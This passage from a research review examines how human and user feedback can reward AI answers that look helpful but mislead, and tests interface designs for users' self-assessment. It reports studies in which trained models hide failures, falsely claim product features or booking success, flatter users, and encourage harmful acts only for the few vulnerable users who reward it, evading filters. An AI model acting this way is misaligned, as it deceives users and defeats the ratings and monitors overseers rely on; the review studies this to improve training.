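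They then fixed the setup for that reward by giving both the model and the reward model the full story, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and having the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had stayed near 50 percent in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but cut text from the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the original failure to improve, but the slight fall in accuracy in the original setup also depended on the older model or the way it answered.

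Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were deliberate. They argued that a reward model without the article imitates realistic supervision, because people short of time can't check every answer against a long article, and that developers with small budgets also cut long texts. This is a reasonable defense of withholding the passage from the reward model, but a weaker one of hiding most of it from the model that has to answer, because even careful ratings can't teach a model to read text it never receives. The original paper didn't mention either limit and described its training as standard practice.

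The critique has limits too. Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three setups. They didn't rerun the programming training, where the code cut off about a third of the problems and capped the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense programs. They also had no people judge the repaired model's answers, so no one knows whether its remaining mistakes were more convincing than before. Even if they were, people could still accept fewer wrong answers overall. If a model is right 72 percent of the time and people approve 70 percent of its wrong answers, they accept about 20 wrong answers in every 100 answers. If a model is right half the time and people approve 47 percent of its wrong answers, they accept about 23.

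Wen and colleagues' measurements of people are still valid, and they show that training can make wrong answers more persuasive to evaluators who are trying hard. But the reading results come from training in which the rating can't reflect correctness and the model has little chance to be correct, so they are poor evidence that RLHF usually has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in practice.

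### Work that happens out of sight

Raters can lack information even when the code has no faults. An agent that installs software or searches the web does most of its work where the user can't see it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyze what RLHF rewards in this situation. They assume that raters choose sensibly given what they believe happened, and that the training procedure wrongly treats those beliefs as full knowledge. Training then maximizes how good the work *appears*, which can differ from its true value in two directions:

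- overestimation = max(0, apparent value − true value)
- underestimation = max(0, true value − apparent value)

In an example from Lang and colleagues, an agent can install a program normally or with any error messages suppressed. Suppose the rater scores a visible failure at −5 and no attempt at 0. When she sees an empty log, she thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the agent never tried and a 10 percent chance that it hid a failure, so she scores the empty log at −0.5. An agent whose installation has failed therefore loses much less by hiding the error than by showing it. The researchers call this deceptive inflation, in which the agent looks better by increasing people's overestimation of its work.

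Suspicious raters can cause the opposite problem. If a program installs silently when all goes well, and raters take silence to mean that the agent skipped the job, the agent gets higher ratings by printing a long log that they would rather not read. This is overjustification, in which the agent makes raters less likely to underestimate its work but leaves the user worse off. It may also help explain why ratings might favor long answers, since people may want visible signs of effort when they can't check the result, even if they don't enjoy reading them.

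Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these problems must appear if events fully determine what the rater sees, the behavior that looks best is not truly the best, and the best behavior does not look best. The proof doesn't establish how large the loss will be, and their experiments used small simulated tasks. They point out that the problem would disappear if raters knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about it. For example, a rater who knew that this agent always hides its failures would no longer give an empty log the benefit of the doubt.

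### Rating advice before the outcome is known

Users often rate advice before they can know how it will turn out. A shopper who has just chosen a television can say whether the conversation was helpful, but not yet whether the television is any good. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call the benefit she expects at this point the foresight value. It depends on her beliefs, which the assistant has just influenced, so the assistant can raise her rating by making her too optimistic. The hindsight value is the benefit expected from the actual outcome, or from a simulation of it that doesn't depend on what the assistant told her. Exaggerated claims don't improve that outcome.

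To test the difference, Liang and colleagues built an imaginary shop. Each customer had a requirement, such as an 8K screen, and three products to choose from. The assistant could see a table of the products' prices and eight other features, some marked as unspecified, while the customer had to ask about them. A customer's utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who paid $1,000 when the cheapest suitable television cost $800 would get 0.8.

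Liang and colleagues trained a small Llama model as a shop assistant, while another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and rated it. When the ratings were given right after the conversation, training steadily raised satisfaction but pushed utility below zero, meaning that the simulated customers would, on average, have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the assistant told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

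The remedy was to show raters a simulated outcome before they gave a rating, such as whether the chosen product met the requirement. Utility and satisfaction then rose together. Training on immediate ratings also lowered utility in simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice, while training on ratings given after seeing the outcome raised it.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop in ten of these scenarios, each with one of two trained assistants. Participants chose from a few set questions, read prepared replies, decided whether to buy, and rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Those who bought something learned whether it met their requirement, and they could then return it. Everyone then rated the assistant again.

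| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for a company that relies on immediate feedback. People rated the two assistants almost identically, although one led to much worse purchases. The ratings didn't reflect that harm, but they don't show that people *prefer* a misleading assistant. No group in the study used the model as it was before this training, so it's unclear how much of the gap came from immediate ratings making the model worse and how much from hindsight making it better.

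Utility declined after training on ratings from a language model playing the customer. Real shoppers might be more skeptical, or might punish an assistant that had misled them before. The experiment is still more relevant to the concern about perceived progress than most studies of training, because the simulated customers overestimated what the conversation had achieved, and training on their estimates made the advice worse. But false claims about the products inflated those estimates, and Liang and colleagues didn't test whether fluent wording alone would have the same effect.

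### Learning whom to please

A model can learn more about users than about annotators, because users describe their lives and problems. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what a model might do with this information. The critics of Wen and colleagues' experiment, including Carroll, stress that feedback from users poses different risks from feedback from annotators.

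Williams and colleagues repeatedly trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed, and users tended to react badly when it admitted the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of the trip. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again, and approved when it encouraged them. The model learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training, even though it had originally been trained to be safe.

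Most real users would not reward such encouragement, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 percent of the users rewarding it. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and gave everyone else suitable advice. Tests on ordinary users would have missed the problem, and two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity did miss it. An average can hide this harm because a rating may track quality well for 98 percent of users and badly for the rest, and a model that can tell the two groups apart can adapt to each.

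Other safeguards helped only partly. Adding ordinary safety data made little difference to the therapy chatbot, even when three-quarters of the training data was safety data. Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This stopped the booking assistant from falsely reporting success, but it learned to discourage users from booking instead, which was harder for the filter to detect.

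Language models played all the users, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward bad advice. The results therefore show what a model can learn from such ratings, but not how many real people would give them. In Meta's trial, Han and colleagues used real users' reactions, and the side effects were milder, such as premature goodbyes and about half as many follow-up questions. But Meta also trained the chatbot on helpfulness and safety, and didn't check whether it treated vulnerable users differently.

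### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 24, 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions three days after the release began, then spent about a day restoring the previous version.

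In its longer account, OpenAI attributes the problem to a combination of changes. The update made new use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A new signal that is harmless by itself can therefore do damage if it reduces the influence of another signal that was correcting its bias.

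User ratings then affected the decision to release the update. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. OpenAI's other tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. Asking users whether they liked the model was a poor check on training that had rewarded it for being liked, because both depended on the same kind of judgment.

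This is the best evidence that user feedback can contribute to such a failure in a widely used product, but it doesn't isolate the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and has not published a comparison of versions trained with and without the thumbs data. Feedback at a larger scale also helped expose the problem, because the company learned from users' reactions within two days of the full release that something was wrong.

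After the rollback, OpenAI committed to testing models for sycophancy before release and to treating behavior problems as grounds for delay, even when user ratings look good.

### How much human ratings matter now

Human ratings are one of several influences on today's assistants. In a 2025 account, OpenAI said that when choosing rewards it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow its Model Spec, a written description of how its models should behave. The account doesn't give the weights, so outsiders can't work out how much a thumbs-up counts. In October 2026, OpenAI said it was exploring ways to teach models the reasons behind the Model Spec's principles. For mathematics and code, developers can also reward results that a program has checked.

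These alternatives reduce the influence of users' sense of progress, but like users' ratings, they can reward bad work when they check too little of the result. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment used an automatic check as the reward, and training on it produced misleading programs because it ran only two easy tests. In Liang and colleagues' shop, the raters were language models, and they still approved of bad advice because they judged it too early.

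Human ratings probably have the most influence where no program can check the answer and written principles leave room for taste, as with the tone of a reply, the quality of an essay or advice about a quarrel. Even a developer who trains mainly on written principles and results that a program can check may choose which version to release based on users' ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

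## Can users be helped to judge their progress more accurately?

Researchers have had more success making people cautious with AI, and helping them learn with it, than making them better judges of how well they did. Each of these can change without the others. Suppose the student who scored 13 out of 20 but guessed 17 hears that assistants often make mistakes, and lowers her guess to 13. She may still not know which seven answers are wrong, and she hasn't learned any more of the material. The warning may also make her reject more of the assistant's wrong answers, but if she rejects just as many right ones, her score won't improve.

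Designers can change what an answer shows, how much of the work the user has to do, or what she finds out about her own performance.

### Showing the model's reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps, known as a reasoning trace, before they answer. Some products show users the trace or a summary of it, and companies promote this as a form of transparency. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) adapted the earlier logic experiment with GPT-4o to test whether traces help people judge their own work. They gave 559 people ten law-school logic problems and an assistant that got only five of them right.

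| Average result | Answer only (187 people) | Summary and answer (189 people) | Full trace, then answer (183 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Estimated score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimation | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Confidence in own answers, 0 to 100 | 80.7 | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| Sensitivity, where 0.5 is chance | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Trust in the AI, 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
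| Used the AI as main source of answers | Not reported | 27.5% | 35.3% |

The fairest comparison is between the answer alone and the answer with a summary, because both came from GPT-5. The summary raised trust and made the session more enjoyable, but did not reliably change scores, overestimation or sensitivity.

People who saw the full trace overestimated their scores the most. Their estimates were no higher than other people's, but their scores were lower. The length of the trace may not be the reason, because the trace came from a different model, gpt-oss-20b, and people had to press a button to see the final answer. The researchers chose problems on which the two models scored equally, but the models may still have differed in how convincing their mistakes were.

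The reliance figures are only a rough guide because they come from people's own descriptions of how they used the assistant. About 29 percent of those who saw summaries and 21 percent of those who saw full traces described working out their own answer and comparing it with the AI's.

Sessions averaged 43 minutes for people who saw only the answer, 59 for those who also saw a summary of the reasoning, and 51 for those who also saw the full reasoning trace. Some of the extra time was spent on questions about the reasoning, which the answer-only group didn't have to answer. The groups reported similar workloads.

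People who found the session more interesting and exciting also tended to overestimate their scores more. Fernandes and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people mistake fluency for good performance. But a session can be interesting without feeling easy. People also rated the session after finishing the problems, so those who thought they had done well may have enjoyed it more for that reason.

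Asking people whether a design makes them more reflective may not reveal whether it helps them judge their progress more accurately. In this experiment, people who reported doing more to plan, monitor and evaluate their thinking with AI tended to overestimate their scores slightly more (correlation 0.18).

### Doubts, sources and disclaimers

Other cues have made people more careful about wrong answers. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reviews studies in which people relied less on answers that expressed uncertainty in the first person, and rejected more wrong answers when the assistant gave sources. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people who saw sources were also more confident in their own answers. That confidence may have been justified if the sources helped them answer correctly.

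Sources may help because they make an answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking it took less effort than doing the task alone. Following a link can be quick, but checking a long chain of reasoning may take as much effort as solving the problem.

Making users more cautious doesn't always improve their judgment. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer logic and estimation questions, see advice from a language model, and answer again. The advice came with a disclaimer, with its uncertain parts highlighted, or with the answer left implicit. These changes reduced reliance on wrong advice, but generally did not make people better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad. In some cases, people became more confident after wrongly accepting or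 rejecting the advice.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A well-known alternative is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75 percent of the time. In the ordinary designs, people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the "cognitive forcing" designs, they saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, clicking to request it, or waiting 30 seconds.

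When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 48 percent of the time with the forcing designs and 64 percent with the ordinary ones. They found the right ingredient 27 percent of the time with the forcing designs and 8 percent with the ordinary ones. People without AI found it 49 percent of the time, so the forcing designs undid less than half of the harm from bad advice.

Across all the questions, people found the right ingredient 57 and 56 percent of the time with the two kinds of design. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that when it was right, people succeeded about 67 percent of the time with the forcing designs and 72 percent with the ordinary ones. The forcing designs may have made people more suspicious of good advice as well as bad, although the difference could be due to chance.

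The experiment's three forcing designs did not differ reliably from one another, so making users wait may work as well as making them commit to an answer first, the approach the experiment is often cited to support. Buçinca and colleagues also measured caution rather than self-assessment, since they did not ask people to estimate their scores. Ward found that writing down an answer before searching Google removed people's extra confidence in their own memory, a result more relevant to self-assessment.

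Later tests of forcing designs have had mixed results:

- *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgments of violence risk. They failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.
- Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, had people decide first and then explained why the AI's choice was better than theirs. They followed wrong advice about as often as people who saw an ordinary explanation. The researchers suggest that an explanation aimed at someone's own choice may be especially persuasive.
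- In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), having people write their own response before seeing the AI's did not prevent the harm from relying on it. They found the extra step too much effort, and relied on the AI more once they no longer had to do it.

How much time people have also matters. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with enough time wrote their best essays when they worked alone first and got access to a language model later. Under time pressure, those who had the model from the start did better. These results are about essay quality, not what people learned or how well they judged their work.

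### Explaining the answer back

Effort can also help people learn, even when the assistant makes no mistakes. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, built a system called Deep3 to test several ways of getting users to put in more effort. They randomly assigned 85 students and recent graduates to one of four versions of an assistant. The standard version gave a single, comprehensive answer. The "future-self" version had users explain its answer in their own words, then corrected misunderstandings. Another version offered counterarguments and plausible wrong answers, and the last gave hints toward the next step instead of the solution.

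Participants used their version to understand an academic concept and to solve a puzzle about weighing coins. After each task, they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question. A researcher graded the answers.

Participants who used the standard assistant rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 but scored only 1.90 out of 3. Those who used the future-self version rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, but scored higher, at 2.36. When both scales are converted to run from 0 to 100, the standard group rated its understanding at 91 and scored 63, while the future-self group rated its understanding at 83 and scored 79.

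This was the closest match of the four versions, but participants may not have judged themselves accurately. A rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular grade, and Eleftheriou and colleagues compared averages without testing whether the match was reliably closer. The study also didn't measure whether participants could tell which parts of their answers were wrong.

The evidence on learning is stronger for guided hints. On the puzzle, participants with hints scored 1.14 standard deviations higher than those with the standard assistant, who averaged 1.40 out of 4. This was the only score difference from the standard-assistant group that remained statistically reliable after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

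The new versions also differed from the standard one in more than the amount of thinking they required. They gave much shorter answers and included optional summaries and quizzes. Participants may have learned more partly because they had less to read.

The paper describes the future-self version as more demanding, but the four groups' ratings of overall workload did not reliably differ. Their ratings of trust and user experience did not reliably differ either. With about 21 people per group, the study could have missed moderate differences. The paper also reports that the future-self group finished the concept task faster than the standard group, but the test statistic is positive, which may mean that the group took longer.

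### Feedback on how people use AI

An assistant can also give users information about their own behavior while still providing answers. *Designing Against Deskilling* tested this in August 2026 with 704 British adults who practiced ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test without AI. One group practiced alone, and the other four had an assistant that gave guidance by default and complete answers when asked.

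Two of the groups with AI received a short note after each practice problem. It described how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice, and pointed out something to notice about their own understanding. For example, a note might say that the assistant had done the working, so the user had practiced reading a solution rather than producing one. The notes did not tell people to use AI less or mention whether their answers were right.

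In two groups, one of which also received the notes, a correct answer earned 10 points if the participant had asked for no help or only guidance, 5 if they had asked for a partial result, and 1 if they had asked for a complete answer.

| Average result | No AI | AI only | AI and notes | AI and points | AI, notes and points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems with a complete answer requested | None | 18% | 13% | 15% | 10% |
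| Score on the unaided test | 65% | 62% | 67% | 58% | 64% |
| Underestimation, out of 6 questions | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Effort during practice, 1 to 9 | 7.63 | 7.55 | 7.24 | 7.84 | 7.51 |

Among people with AI, those who received the notes asked for complete answers on about 5 percentage points fewer problems, on average, than those who did not. They also scored about 5 points higher on the unaided test, with a confidence interval from just below zero to 10.7. The difference in scores was significant on the one-sided statistical test the researchers had specified in advance, but the gain in learning is uncertain. The points made no reliable difference to either result.

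People with notes still used AI and sometimes asked for complete answers. About 38 percent of the group with notes alone asked for one at least once, compared with 39 percent of the AI-only group. But after asking for a complete answer, people with notes asked for another on the next problem 56 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for those without notes. People with notes scored about as well on the test as people who had practiced alone, so the notes may have prevented a loss without making AI better than ordinary practice.

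The notes did not make people better judges of their performance. Before the test, every group predicted a lower score than it got, so there was no average overestimation to correct. Predictions may have been modest because people knew the test would measure what they could do without AI, and because they had seen the correct solution after each practice problem. Sensitivity did not reliably differ between groups either, but that result covers only 401 people, because sensitivity can't be calculated for someone who gets every question right or every question wrong.

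The notes did not measurably increase effort, though reading nine of them must have taken some time. The experiment did not test whether people liked them.

### Feedback on results

People need information about their results, not just their behavior, to discover that they have overestimated a score. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) revisits a tutorial by He and colleagues that improved self-assessment in logical reasoning. Among people who had misjudged themselves at first, the average size of the error fell from 1.67 to 1.14. Some of this improvement would probably have happened without the tutorial, because people selected for a large error tend to make a smaller one next time.

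The tutorial did not help them resist misleading advice. Its estimated effect on their final accuracy was −1.4 percentage points (confidence interval −8.9 to +6.0). This is the reverse of the result with the notes, which appeared to help people learn but did not improve their judgments.

Practice can also teach people to judge an assistant. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people became better over repeated trials at judging whether an AI was right, even when higher confidence meant lower accuracy. They could have learned this only by finding out which answers were right. Users often don't get this feedback in everyday use, and Yu and colleagues found that a few minutes of experience with AI strengthened the speedup illusion. Users who learn when an assistant is reliable may also still not know how much they could do on their own.

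### Would useful friction survive users' ratings?

A company that kept whichever version users rated higher could drop some useful designs. People in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment found the forcing designs more complex and were slightly less willing to use them often (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78), though the difference in willingness could be due to chance. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, that difference was larger and statistically reliable (3.44 compared with 3.75). These people also gained most from the forcing designs when the AI was wrong. A company choosing by ratings would probably keep reasoning summaries because they raised trust and enjoyment, even though they did not improve scores or self-assessment.

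However, users don't dislike every design that makes them work. Kestin and colleagues' physics tutor withheld complete solutions, yet students felt more engaged with it than in class. Users may accept effort more readily when they can see that it is helping. Eleftheriou and colleagues warn that users may abandon a tool that makes them feel less capable, even if it has given them a more accurate view of themselves. They couldn't test this because their study had only one session.

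The value of extra checking also depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Suppose a 30-second delay helps people catch an extra 19 percent of its errors, roughly the gain in the meal experiment. Over 100 answers, the delay adds up to 50 minutes. If 25 answers are wrong, people catch about five more errors, which is about ten minutes of waiting for each. If only two are wrong, each extra error caught takes more than two hours of waiting on average. That may be worthwhile in medicine, but most people would reasonably turn off the delay when choosing a recipe.

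Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only when this is likely to improve the decision, and *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* suggests doing so when the AI is not highly confident. Both approaches require a way to detect the system's doubtful answers. Steyvers and colleagues found that models' internal probabilities give some indication of which answers are doubtful. For someone trying to learn, though, an answer's accuracy is a poor guide to when to require more effort from her, because even a perfect solution can take away the practice she needs.

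The reasoning-trace, meal, Deep3 and fraction experiments each lasted a single session, so they don't show whether people keep better habits or start ignoring the prompts. Bastani and colleagues' field experiment with high-school students ran longer, but students who practiced with the hint-giving tutor still wrongly thought it had improved their exam results.

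## Can feedback be collected or corrected so that it tracks results?

Developers can correct ratings for a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, and they can ask for ratings later, when people know more about how things turned out. Neither step removes errors that no rater notices. Finding those errors requires measuring results in another way, at least for a sample of sessions.

### Adjusting votes for style

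The best-known correction is style control, which public arenas use in their rankings. Li and colleagues did this for Chatbot Arena in three steps:

1. For each vote, compute the difference in length between the two answers as a share of their combined length. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by about 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. Do the same for headers, lists and bold text, and put all four measures on a common scale.
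2. Fit the choice model to all the votes at once, estimating a strength for each AI model and a weight for each style feature.
3. Rank the models by strength alone, as if every pair of answers had the same style.

Length had a weight of 0.249, and no other feature had a weight above 0.031. If one model beats another 60 percent of the time and its answers are one unit longer on this scale, its log-odds of winning are 0.41, and length accounts for 0.25 of that. At equal length, it would win about 54 percent of the time.

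| Rank in Chatbot Arena, August 2024 | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

A similar method corrects AI judges' choices for answer length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, 2024) applied it to a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. They predicted the judge's choices from the model's identity, the difference in length between the two answers and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length difference to zero and averaged the predicted win rates.

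Before the correction, the baseline model won 22.9 percent of comparisons with its own normal answers when told to be concise, and 64.3 percent when told to give as much detail as possible. After the correction, its win rate ranged from 41.9 to 51.6 percent. One older version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places in the ranking.

The correction also raised the benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, so the judge's rankings moved closer to people's. But people's votes also favor long answers, so the higher correlation doesn't show that the rankings got closer to correctness.

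People can also exploit a correction for length. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. These mostly useless answers had an uncorrected win rate of 3.7 percent, but a simple version of the correction treated the losses as an effect of length and raised the rate to 25.9 percent. A safeguard reduced this to 12.2 percent. Even when nobody is cheating, the method needs both long and short answers from each model, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out. If a model always writes long answers, its record can't show how well its short ones would do.

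### Quality that goes with style

The main objection to style control is that it also removes credit for real quality. Suppose each extra unit of length raises an answer's log-odds of winning by 0.10 because voters like length, and by another 0.15 because longer answers contain more of what voters need. The two effects can't be separated from votes alone, and no one records quality directly, so the estimated weight on length will be about 0.25. Style control then subtracts all 0.25, and a model whose answers are one unit longer loses the 0.15 that came from more useful content.

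Choosing which features to count as style involves the same problem. *MedArena* (2026), which ranks models by clinicians' votes, counts the presence of citations as style. Citations can make a weak answer look authoritative, but they also let a clinician check it.

When Zilinskas and colleagues looked at the French arena's live ranking in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. The researchers note that people's expectations aren't independent evidence for the adjusted order, even though many would find it more plausible. Their comparison with outside benchmarks can't show which order is more accurate for these two models, because the main index they used had no matching scores for either. They recommend publishing both kinds of ranking, which seems right, since the gap between them shows how much a model's place depends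 on presentation.

Some biases are safer to correct for than others. In May 2026, Arena, the company that now runs Chatbot Arena, found that voters in a new type of comparison favored the answer on the left, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. It added a term to its ranking model to correct for this. An answer's place on the screen has nothing to do with its quality, so this correction doesn't remove anything useful. Correcting for tone, like correcting for length, could. Arena also developed a control for positive sentiment, but acknowledges that positive answers may be better. For web search, Arena went back to unadjusted scores in August 2025 because style had different effects there.

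None of these adjustments helps when voters miss a factual error. Those voters judge the answer to be good, so their votes raise the model's estimated strength rather than the weight on style.

### Retraining on edited answers

Adjusting a ranking doesn't change the reward models used in training. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to correct those models directly in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They prepared pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both versions had gone through the same kind of editing. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

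The scores of four reward models went against the human majority's choice on 39.4 percent of the pairs, compared with about 50 percent for random choice. The mismatch was greatest for vagueness and jargon, at more than half of the pairs. The scores also strongly favored lists, but so did people, so the mismatch there was only about 15 percent.

The reward models seem to have amplified small patterns in their training data. In a sample of 2,500 examples, when only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4 percent of the time. That is close to an even split, and the answers with jargon may have been better for other reasons.

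To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues took existing pairs of answers that both lacked a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the answer annotators had rejected. They then trained the reward models to prefer the other answer. Average disagreement fell to 32.5 percent, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for agreement with the user.

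The researchers attribute these increases to overcorrection. The reward models had not rated lists or agreement more highly than people did, but the new examples always paired the feature with a rejected answer, which trained the models to penalize it. The method therefore works best when a developer already knows that the reward model overvalues a feature.

Retraining the reward model also can't correct the raters' mistakes. Success is measured by agreement with the majority of people, so even a perfectly retrained model would still prefer a confident wrong answer whenever most people do.

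### Asking again later

People can correct some of their own mistakes if developers ask them after they have used the answer. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension built to collect these later ratings in everyday use. The extension identifies conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on nine subjects, including travel, shopping and homework, and asks the user to rate them on five-point scales. If the user later opens an email, such as a hotel booking, that is on the same subject and shares enough words with the conversation, the extension shows the original exchange and asks whether they would now rate it differently. It also asks permission to share their browsing history from the time in between.

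The design is more convincing than the results so far. Eight people used the extension for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average. They changed their trust rating in 40 conversations, lowering it in 32. Ratings of relevance, accuracy and clarity also mostly fell when they changed, but only the fall in trust was statistically significant (*p* = 0.045). With five scales, there was roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one would reach significance even if there was no real effect.

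Later ratings could reflect errors that users discover only after their first rating. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it was no longer in force.

However, Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were correct or the decisions turned out well. They acknowledge that people may have revised their ratings because of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a past decision by what one has learned since. Asking people whether they would change a rating may also encourage them to change it. An email only suggests that someone acted on the advice. More than half of the 182 recorded conversations never got a second rating, and those may have been the ones that led to no result.

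Later ratings help only if events reveal the error to the user. In Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, learning whether a product met the requirement was enough to reveal it. But many users of Claude.ai who had adopted false beliefs still held them when their conversations ended, and a student who never works without AI may not discover what she failed to learn. Luck also affects later ratings, since good advice can turn out badly. Its effect averages out over many sessions, so a company needs more of them.

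Delayed ratings are also harder to train on. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want AI companies to offer an optional mode for personal advice and judge it by outcomes such as less regret and steady progress toward a goal. They acknowledge that such outcomes are rarer and noisier than immediate ratings. If someone regrets a decision after weeks of conversation, it is hard to tell which replies contributed.

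### More time, more expertise and separate questions

In the closest available evidence, about 50 minutes per review was not enough time for annotators to give reliable feedback. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, had contractors from the group that rated answers for ChatGPT's training review code. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code, but they caught far fewer deliberately inserted bugs than AI models did. The researchers mainly blame the short reviews, followed by gaps in the contractors' knowledge of particular code libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. They didn't compare long reviews with short ones, so the contractors might have done even worse with less time.

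Seeing more of a model's work may reduce the influence of formatting. In an analysis of the French arena that considered only formatting, Zilinskas and colleagues found that one standard deviation more bold text raised the odds of winning by 30 percent after a single question and by 7 percent after a longer conversation. But users chose whether to continue, so the longer conversations may have involved different people and different questions.

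Asking several annotators also helps. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), people checked whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. Individuals were right 75.1 percent of the time, and the majority verdict of about five people was right 80.6 percent. A majority vote removes mistakes that people make independently, but if the same confidently worded sentence misleads most of them, adding more people makes the wrong verdict more likely.

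Separate questions about correctness and style are useful if annotators have something to check the answer against. Hosking and colleagues found that people's overall impression of an answer affected their judgment of its accuracy even when they rated accuracy separately. McAleese and colleagues partly avoided this by asking whether a code review mentioned a specific known bug. They asked separately whether the review was thorough, whether it raised false or trivial problems, and how helpful it was overall. Annotators agreed with one another more when they had a description of the bug.

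METR's advice to define value carefully serves a similar purpose in surveys about time savings.

### Helping annotators find errors

The same contractors did better with help from AI. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to point out problems in code. They had contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one, so that the training examples had known answers. Contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used the rankings to train the critic with RLHF.

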